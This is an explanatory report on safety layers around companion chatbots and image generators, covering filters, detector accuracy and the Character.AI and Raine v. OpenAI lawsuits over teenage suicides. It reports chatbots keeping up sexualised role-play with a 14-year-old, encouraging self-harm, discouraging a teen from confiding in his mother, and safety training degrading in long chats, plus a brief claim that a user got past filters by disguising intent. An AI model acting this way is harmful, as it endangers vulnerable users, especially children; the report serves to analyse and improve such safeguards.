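# Safety layers for AI companion chatbots and AI image generators: self-harm guidance, harms to minors and filter evasion

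## How companion chatbots, image generators and safety layers work

A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, is one that its maker sells as a friend, partner or character to talk to. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a chatbot for all-purpose use, though some people treat it as a companion too. An AI image generator makes a picture from a written request, sometimes starting from an uploaded photograph. Children use all three in large numbers. Chatbots have given teenagers guidance on self-harm, and image generators have produced sexualised pictures of children and of real people, despite filters meant to stop them.

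Those filters are one kind of safety layer, which is any check around a model that prevents, detects or responds to harmful use or output. Some safety layers come from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot or image generator. Others are third-party safety layers, which come from an outside organisation such as a vendor of age checks or a body that keeps a list of known abuse images. The choice of supplier affects who can repair a layer after it fails, and complicates the question of who is responsible for the harm.

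### The parts of a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which writes its reply a fragment of a word at a time. The app's operator may not have built the model. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion apps which models they were running in September 2025 and published the answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. About a third of Character.AI's models were its own. Another company or an online community had fine-tuned the rest, meaning trained them further towards a particular behaviour. Two-thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones, and Chub AI ran only community models.

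The character is mostly text. Before the user's first message, the operator's software gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that sets its role, tone and limits. In a companion app, these instructions include the character's name, history, way of talking and relationship to the user. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists friends, romantic partners and anime figures among the types on offer, some ready-made and some written by users. Nomi's customers supply their companion's backstory, appearance, preferences and boundaries. Some of the text that steers the model may therefore come from someone the operator has never vetted.

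The surrounding software also handles memory, because the model retains nothing between replies. For each new message, the software combines the system prompt, the recent conversation and saved notes about the user into one text, which the model continues. This text has a maximum length, so in a long relationship the early messages drop out and only summaries or retrieved excerpts remain. A teenager's disclosure from last month reaches the model only if the software saved it.

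Companion chatbots also have features that encourage long use. In Brookings' panel discussion *AI companion bots as a public health issue* (2026), the law professor Gaia Bernstein listed those she considers addictive: notifications like those on social media, a human voice, expressions of desire and need, invented backstories, memories of the user, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing and praising. Another panellist, the health-law scholar Sara Gerke, said that for-profit companies design these products to keep people using them. The panel supported the claim of addictiveness more with argument than with measurement, but encouraging long use conflicts with safety whether or not the features are addictive. The same steady agreement that is pleasant when a user complains about a teacher is dangerous when that user talks about self-harm, and any safety layer that interrupts the conversation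 works against the aim of keeping people using the product.

A general assistant runs on the same kind of model as a companion chatbot, but its system prompt typically describes a helper instead of a person with a past, and its makers market it for getting tasks done. The two are becoming more alike. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) observe in *Talking to machines*, a survey report for eSafety, that both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. Half of the children in their survey who had used an assistant had used it for personal or social reasons. Safeguards that cover only products sold as companions will miss much of this use.

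### From a prompt to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise in steps to a large collection of captioned pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and teach a neural network to predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction gives a slightly cleaner picture. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and repeats that cleaning step, often dozens of times. A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that steer each step towards a picture that fits the prompt. If the user uploads a photograph, the system works from that too, so it can change a real person's clothing and keep the face. The output is a new picture, so it will generally not appear in a list of known pictures.

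### Where the safety layers sit

In one invented example, a fifteen-year-old tells a companion character that she has been thinking about hurting herself. In another, a user uploads a photograph of a classmate to an image generator and asks for a sexualised version. The second request is an example of nudification, which is the use of AI to make a picture of a clothed real person appear naked or sexualised.

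Age assurance is the earliest check, made before a user types anything into a chatbot or image generator. It covers any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age, and the result can block a child or move them to a stricter version of the product. The operator usually runs the weakest form, a box that asks for a date of birth. App stores add age ratings. Specialist vendors tend to provide identity document checks and facial age estimates.

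The next layer is the prompt filter, which checks what the user types or uploads before the model answers. It may be a list of forbidden words, but more often it is a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples to give each message a risk score) or a guard model (a separate AI model that labels a message or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe). The girl's message should trigger the filter, but she should get a caring response rather than a bare refusal, so a filter that can only block will serve her badly. In the classmate's case, the filter can inspect both the words and the photograph. It can also compare the photograph's digital fingerprint with a stored list of fingerprints from known abuse images, a technique called hash matching. Large operators commonly write their own classifiers, while smaller ones can use a published guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard. The fingerprint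 lists come from outside bodies such as the US-based National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

If the request gets through, the next safeguard is the model's own training. Developers fine-tune chat models on examples of good answers to dangerous messages, so that the model tends to decline requests for a method and respond with concern. What an image model can produce depends heavily on the pictures it was trained on. Abuse images must be removed from the training data, but eSafety warns that a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may still be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes AI-generated material. Whoever trained the model controls this layer. That is often an outside company, and the operator may not know what data it used. The operator can fine-tune the model again, but careless fine-tuning can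 also weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into it.

An output filter checks the model's output before the user sees it. This is needed because harmless-looking prompts can produce harmful answers and some harmful prompts get past the prompt filter. In a chat, the filter checks the draft reply, ideally together with the preceding messages. In an image generator, a classifier checks the finished image. Output filters come from much the same suppliers as prompt filters, and sometimes the company that hosts the model provides the filtering as part of the service. Chai, another of the four apps, told eSafety that an outside company hosted one of Chai's own models and ran the safety checks on it.

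For the girl, the most useful layer may be referral to help, through a message with a crisis line number or, in some products, an alert to a parent. The operator decides what triggers the message and how it is worded, and a charity or public service answers the calls. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by a US advocacy group, asked children aged 9 to 17 who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI whether a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support. Only 39% said yes, rising to 48% among those who felt lonely often or sometimes. Many of those conversations will have been about minor problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots failed to refer children who needed help. The image request leads instead to a warning, a suspended account and, where the material is CSAM, a report to NCMEC,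 which US law requires from US companies that find such material on their services.

Human review is the last layer and usually happens after the event. Moderators read flagged conversations and users' complaints, hear appeals, and correct the filter's mistakes. Engineers then retrain the filter on those corrections. Some moderators are the operator's employees and others are contractors. Of the sixteen moderators that Character.AI reported in September 2025, eleven were contractors.

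### How to tell whether a detector works

Prompt filters, output filters and crisis detectors all sort messages into dangerous and harmless, and all make two kinds of mistake. In a hypothetical set of 100 messages, ten of them from users in real danger, a detector might miss some of those ten and flag some of the other 90.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
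| Harmless messages | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag (81 of 90, or 90%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (8 of 17, or 47%).

Precision depends on how rare the danger is, so a detector that does well in tests can do poorly in practice. If the same detector screens 100,000 messages of which only 100 are dangerous, it still catches 80 of those, but it also flags a tenth of the 99,900 harmless ones. These 9,990 false alarms reduce precision to 0.8%, and a moderator would have to open about 126 flagged messages to find one dangerous message. Accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

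An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher risk score before the detector flags a message, but the detector will then miss more people in danger. The sensible threshold depends on what happens when a message is flagged. Showing a helpline number to someone who didn't need it does little harm, but alerting a parent or the police by mistake does much more.

Stacking filters helps less when they learned from similar examples, because they will tend to miss the same messages. Two filters that each miss 20% of dangerous messages would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but could miss close to 20% if their mistakes overlapped.

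### How many minors use these products

Published figures for companion use among minors range from 8% to 72%. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. In February and March 2026, Australia's eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion.

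Most of the gap seems to come from different definitions of an AI companion. Robb and Mann described AI companions to their respondents as digital friends or characters and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count, so the teenagers decided whether their own use qualified. The Australian children picked product names from a list, and the researchers then sorted the products by how their makers market them, so ChatGPT counted as an assistant however the child used it. Age explains little of the gap, since the Australian figure for teenagers alone is 10%.

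In the Australian data, Herbert and colleagues found that 54% of the children who had used either kind of product had done so for personal or social reasons, which works out at about 43% of all the children surveyed. That category is broad because it includes advice about physical health, which people also look up on search engines. A narrower category, chatting about feelings or challenges, covers about 17% of all the children.

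Both headline figures for "companion use", 72% and 8%, should be given with their definitions. The 72% is probably too high. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Robb himself wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the models underneath them. In the same survey, only 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships. The 8% may be somewhat low, even by its own definition. That survey recruited children through their parents from an online panel, and some may not have mentioned an app their parents didn't know about. Fewer than half of the parents of companion users knew.

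Figures in other surveys also depend on the question. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 1,458 American teenagers, found that 64% used chatbots, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% used them for emotional support or advice. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, Pew found that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, not far from the Australian result. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people worldwide aged 15 to 22, a range that includes adults, found that 33% had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

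Children start using chatbots before 13, the minimum age set by the most popular ones. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 36% of American nine-year-olds had used one, and that 73% of children had by age 13. Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 41% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI image or video generator. In Australia, a fifth of the children who used assistants or companions had given them photographs of themselves or their friends.

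The children most at risk are over-represented among chatbot users. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion chatbot, compared with 7% of children without a disability. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Students who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research cautioned that it's unclear from the data whether chatbots worsen students' distress or distressed students are more likely to use them. Either way, crisis detectors in these products will have to handle more real crises than the share of such children in the population would suggest.

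## Character.AI: from a teenager's death to a ban on open-ended chat for minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had been using Character.AI for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. She later told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company, according to the education news site K-12 Dive.

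Much of what the public knows about his use of the app comes from *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway's ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. At that stage of a US lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a win. The order's account of Setzer's life is therefore Garcia's, and the case ended before either side had to prove anything at trial.

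### The messages and the claim about cause

Setzer talked mostly to characters imitating Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen from the *Game of Thrones* stories. The order reproduces excerpts that Garcia highlighted in her complaint. In one, the Daenerys character asks him to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest in him. In another, the Rhaenyra character addresses him as a child and joins in sexualised role-play. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

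The excerpts also touch on self-harm. Setzer writes that he feels meaningless in a cruel world but will keep living for Daenerys, and he asks her not to hurt herself "either", which suggests that the character had just asked the same of him. In their last conversation, he promises to come home to her, and the character asks him to come as soon as possible. He asks what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character replies, asking him to do so. He took his own life moments later.

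Those last lines don't mention suicide, and the excerpts contain no explicit instruction to die. Given what followed, "home" probably meant death to Setzer, but a model continuing a romantic story would give much the same reply to a character returning from war. The excerpts do show that the app kept up a sexualised romance with a 14-year-old who had talked about hurting himself, and that it gave a dangerous reply to an ambiguous message.

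The complaint goes further and alleges that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and that it caused his death. It cites an undated journal entry in which he wrote that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys character. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away five days before he died, and he later found it and used the app for the last time. This sequence of events fits Garcia's explanation, but it would also fit if he was already becoming ill and turned to the app for comfort. Both may be true, since a companion chatbot could worsen an illness that it didn't start.

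### What the court decided in May 2025

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it, and they left in 2021 to start their own company. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. All the defendants sought dismissal, arguing mainly that the app was not legally a product and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred the claims.

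The first argument matters because the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if nobody proves that it was careless. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, so a reader can't sue a publisher over a defective idea. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned flaws in the app itself, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions" that users met in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The design flaws at issue included the lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem, so under this reasoning a missing safety layer can itself be the defect.

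In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that the government can't constitutionally force websites to check ages, so the lack of a check can't be a defect. His first objection seems too broad, because a judge can assess an age check or a report button without reading anything the characters wrote. It is stronger when applied to the app's human-like manner, which the complaint also treats as a defect, because that manner consists largely of words.

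Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output, as a beer seller in an earlier Supreme Court case could defend its customers' rights. The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court had protected as speech because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and other familiar devices. Conway replied that resembling a protected medium was not enough and that the company had to explain how the two were alike. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

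She concluded only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", and did not rule that it isn't. The legal news service MLex reported that the company would have a chance to make its case with evidence. Goldman thinks even this went too far, because stringing words together is speech, and that the harder question is who the speaker is. He is probably right about the words themselves, but a court would still have had to decide how far the protection extends to a product that holds sexualised conversations with a child.

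Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Google would not have been the supplier of a defective part if Character Technologies had only used techniques that Google had published, but Garcia alleged more, including that Google had contributed technology to the app and tailored its cloud computing services to the company's needs. She also cited internal Google research on the dangers of such models as evidence that Google knew of the risk. Goldman warns that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model liable for what someone else builds with it. Such a rule would apply widely, because many companion apps run models made by others.

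The court dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, but allowed her claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to proceed. It left other questions for later, including whether the app was defective, whether a defect caused Setzer's death, what Google knew and whether Florida courts had jurisdiction over the founders.

The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the First Amendment analysis as cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, both digital rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

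### The settlement

Conway did not consider the speech question again. On 7 January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms. The Colorado case concerned Juliana Peralta, who died at 13. In a Texas case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and described killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

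The settlement spares the families years of litigation and the risk of losing, but it leaves the central claims untested. No jury heard experts argue about whether the app caused Setzer's death, or whether an age check or a better crisis detector would have prevented it. A trial might also have made public the company's records of how often its filters triggered and how its staff responded. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies paid because they expected to lose or because they wanted to avoid the publicity. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order, but other courts don't have to follow it.

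### From pop-ups to a ban

Character.AI had been adding safeguards since about the time Garcia sued. In October 2024 it announced changes to its models for minors, and by December it had a separate model for users under 18, tuned to be more cautious about romance and other sensitive subjects. It also introduced a pop-up that referred users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm, and a notice that appeared after an hour on the app. It later added parental controls.

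A trigger that looks for phrases about self-harm would probably have missed Setzer's last messages, in which he promised to come home. A detector that also took into account his earlier messages about hurting himself would have had a better chance. The stricter model helps only if the company knows the user is a child. A notice about time spent chatting leaves the decision to stop with a user who may feel unable to.

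Reporters were still finding failures in October 2025, when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism tested a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations. The chatbot kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. If she was using an adult account, the app would not have used its under-18 model, and nothing in the conversation made it switch.

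On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat rather than keep trying to make it safe for them. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the ban would take full effect for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company cited questions from regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating it and six other firms over chatbots' effects on children. The company also announced a new age assurance system, which the ban would depend on to identify minors.

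Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way. Garcia called the age checks "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work. Meetali Jain, another lawyer for the families, welcomed the ban as a first step but said the company had not explained how it would help teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a character and were about to lose it. She also said the company had kept the design features that create such dependence in place for adults.

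Later evidence on whether the ban worked is weak. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says that the restriction applies only to users who report being under 18, so children can easily get into open-ended chats by giving a false birthdate. It also says that the new Stories feature lets minors set up scenes of explicit relationships and violence. These are allegations by a state suing the company, but a reporter or researcher could easily check them.

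A year after the ban, state attorneys general claimed that 2.1 million of the app's 21 million American accounts still belonged to minors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The figure doesn't show how many minors were still chatting, because some accounts may have been dormant and others may have belonged to teenagers who used only the permitted features. A count based on the ages that users gave would also miss minors who had lied.

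### Kentucky's suit and the unsealed passages

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders, but not Google, on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement with the families. It was the first state to bring a chatbot harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists violations of the state's data protection act among the claims. Kentucky wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the company from offering what the state calls dangerous technology.

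Garcia had to link the app to one death, while Kentucky is suing over a pattern of unfair and deceptive conduct towards its residents. In its complaint, the state cites chatbots based on characters from young children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Paw Patrol*, and contrasts the company's description of child safety as a "top priority" with what it says the chatbots did. It also quotes an interview in which Shazeer said he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". The state alleges that the app lacks parental controls, which is hard to reconcile with the features the company had announced, though it may mean that those features were too weak to count.

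Many of the allegations were blacked out until 7 October 2026, when the attorney general filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several examples that the state dates to 2025. One chatbot insulted a user unhappy about their appearance and recommended extreme dieting. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-injury. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves.

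If the transcripts are accurate, these replies reached users after the company had introduced its helpline pop-up and its under-18 model. At least some of the users were children, according to the filing, which doesn't give every user's age. Age hardly matters for judging the output filter, because no user should receive such replies. The email suggests that the company had a direct warning seven months before it announced the ban, however its staff responded.

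Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Someone may have written a character to be cruel or steered a conversation towards a shocking reply, and neither would be apparent from a short extract. Character.AI did not immediately respond to his request for comment, but has previously said that it prioritises users' safety. A Google spokesman said that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products, a claim that Garcia's suit would have tested.

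Another reporter, Oberoi (2026), writes in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that he tried to get similar replies and couldn't. He notes that the company had added safeguards since the original conversations, but doesn't say how many conversations he tried or with which characters. His result is encouraging but can't show much. If one conversation in a thousand produced a harmful reply, someone who tried twenty would have a 98% chance of seeing none. At that rate, an app with 20 million monthly users, the figure in Kentucky's complaint, would still produce at least 20,000 such conversations a month.

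### Bankruptcy and sale

Five days after Kentucky filed the unredacted complaint, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. The ban on open-ended chat for minors may also have reduced its user numbers and revenue, but the announcement gives no figures that would separate the effect of the ban from that of the lawsuits.

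The sale soon raised a new child-safety problem, because the company's assets included its users' chat histories. The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed a day before Character.AI named it in court papers. The judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's conversations.

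The company announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app, its brand and its models with a bid of more than $32 million. In 2025 Disney had demanded that the app remove Disney characters because chatbots based on them could be harmful to children. Disney will now pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. Both deals need the approval of the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

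Bankruptcy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for past harm. US law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company but exempts governments enforcing public protection laws, so Kentucky may be able to continue its lawsuit. If it wins penalties from the company, it will have to compete with other creditors for the money. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of the seller's old debts. The two founders are also defendants in Kentucky, and the company's bankruptcy does not by itself protect them.

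The new owner says it is committed to the app's existing safety and privacy standards. The announcement doesn't mention the ban on open-ended chat, which was the old company's decision and not a term of any published settlement. It says no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. That promise depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors. If a fourteen-year-old gave an adult's birthdate and the age checks didn't catch him, his conversations would be transferred too.

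## ChatGPT as a teenager's confidant: the Raine case and the state lawsuits

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT, a general assistant, in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents found the conversations on his devices, and in August 2025 they sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

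Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, prepared for the family in October 2025, is the most detailed public account. It alleges that ChatGPT gave Raine information about suicide methods, assessed preparations he had photographed and offered to help him write a note to his parents. After a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise not to open up to her about his pain. According to the complaint, he also wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If the complaint quotes it fairly, this exchange is among the worst for OpenAI, because Raine wanted someone to step in, which is the purpose of a referral to help.

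OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

### What the classifiers flagged

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation classifier scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm, violence and sexual content. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Raine's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

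The complaint presents these scores as ones OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers could have obtained similar scores by running the saved chats through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what information its staff or software had in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's internal logs would show whether the scores were recorded then.

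The number of messages a system acts on depends heavily on its threshold. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less and only 23 scored above 90%, though 23 is still a lot of high-confidence warnings about one boy.

The photograph of his preparations that Raine uploaded on his last night allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. An image classifier that judges a picture without its context may find only a household object, and this picture was alarming mainly because of the months of conversation before it. Sewell Setzer's last messages to his Character.AI companion were similarly ambiguous out of context. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed Raine's isolation, his earlier attempts and the date he had stated.

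The complaint emphasizes OpenAI's documentation, which it says lists the classifier's accuracy on self-harm as up to 99.8%. OpenAI later estimated that only 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects something that rare.

The family's lawyers also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Raine mentioned it 213 times. Some of ChatGPT's mentions presumably came in messages that urged him to get help, so the total doesn't measure how often it encouraged suicide.

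### What followed from a flag

The complaint alleges that no flag ever stopped a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the company's website in the month the family sued, describes the intended safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct the user to a crisis line. The system blocked replies that a classifier judged to break the safety rules, with stronger protection for minors. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which a user was planning to harm someone else, and could involve the police. The company described no such review for self-harm, and said it didn't refer those cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy.

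For a user like Raine, the response to a flag therefore depended almost entirely on what the model wrote next, and nobody outside the conversation would have learned of the danger. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents and, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), to a person nominated by an adult user.

The family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused other requests, such as for the full text of a copyrighted book. This shows that OpenAI could block a request, but not that ending the conversation would have been right. A person in crisis who meets a flat refusal may stop telling anyone. Blocking only the replies about suicide methods, while continuing to talk and bringing in a human being, would have addressed both concerns.

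The amended complaint adds that OpenAI loosened the model's instructions twice. The 2022 rules allegedly required the model to refuse questions about self-harm outright. A version dated 8 May 2024 told it to give users who asked such questions space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead. The plaintiffs' press summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), says these revisions move their legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

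Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and the complaint blames the February change. He was also becoming more unwell over those months, which could explain much of the rise. The instruction to keep listening is defensible in itself, but it makes users' safety depend heavily on the rule against discussing methods, which failed repeatedly if the transcripts are accurate.

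### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the filing as saying he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his last weeks, including people he trusted. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued Raine broke the terms of use and got around the safety filters by disguising his intentions.

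The two sides don't seem to disagree about his earlier illness. The complaint itself quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history counts against any claim that ChatGPT created the risk, but leaves open whether ChatGPT made his death more likely or hastened it.

The hundred referrals are weaker evidence for OpenAI than they first appear, because they suggest that the model often detected the danger and kept repeating a response that failed. A counsellor whose client kept ignoring the same advice would try a different approach.

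Disguised requests may explain some of ChatGPT's earlier answers, but only the full transcripts can show how many. They don't explain the last conversation as the complaint quotes it. In that conversation, Raine said plainly what his preparations were for, and ChatGPT's reply included the words "I know what you're asking".

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that violates those safeguards. The company explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

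Over a long chat, the training has less influence on the next reply, even though the model's stored parameters don't change. OpenAI didn't say why, but the way language models work suggests an explanation. A model continues the text it has been given. At the start of a chat, that text is mostly the operator's instructions and one worrying message, which looks much like the examples developers use to teach safe answers. Several hundred messages later, most of the text is the conversation itself, including many warm and agreeable replies from the chatbot, so the most likely continuation is another reply in the same style. If developers trained the model mainly on short exchanges, it has had little training in breaking that pattern. Early disclosures may also have dropped out of the text because its length is limited.

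Raine's use of ChatGPT was extreme. According to the complaint, it averaged 3.7 hours a day by March and eventually exceeded 650 messages a day.

This drift can explain why the model wrote harmful replies, but not why the output filter let them through, since the filter can check each draft separately, however long the chat has lasted. OpenAI attributed the filter's failures to a classifier that sometimes underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. The two layers therefore failed in the same conversations for different reasons, and fixing the model's behaviour in long chats would not fix the filter.

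### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million people a week at the 900 million weekly users the company reported in February 2026. The estimate covers users of all ages, and OpenAI warned that it could change substantially as its methods improve.

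At ChatGPT's size, a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of users would raise about nine million false alarms a week, far too many for human reviewers to read. But repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, so an operator could reserve human review for accounts with dozens of high-scoring messages. By the family's figures, Raine's account would have been among the first reviewed.

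OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It didn't publish the rate before or after the update, so the number of bad replies that remained is unknown. Its test on over 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations is more informative. The share of replies that OpenAI's software graded as acceptable rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Raine had used. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they assessed, so any score depends partly on who did the grading.

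OpenAI claimed "over 95% reliability" in long conversations on a new set of hard cases. That would be a good result if 95% of conversations contained no failures. But if 95% of individual replies were free of failures, and failures were independent, a chat with 50 replies about suicide would have a 92% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

OpenAI has since worked on carrying safety information forward in short summaries of earlier signs of risk. The company, again relying on its own measurement, reported that this improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model. The summaries address the right problem, since much of the evidence about Raine was in older messages.

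### An outside test with invented teenagers

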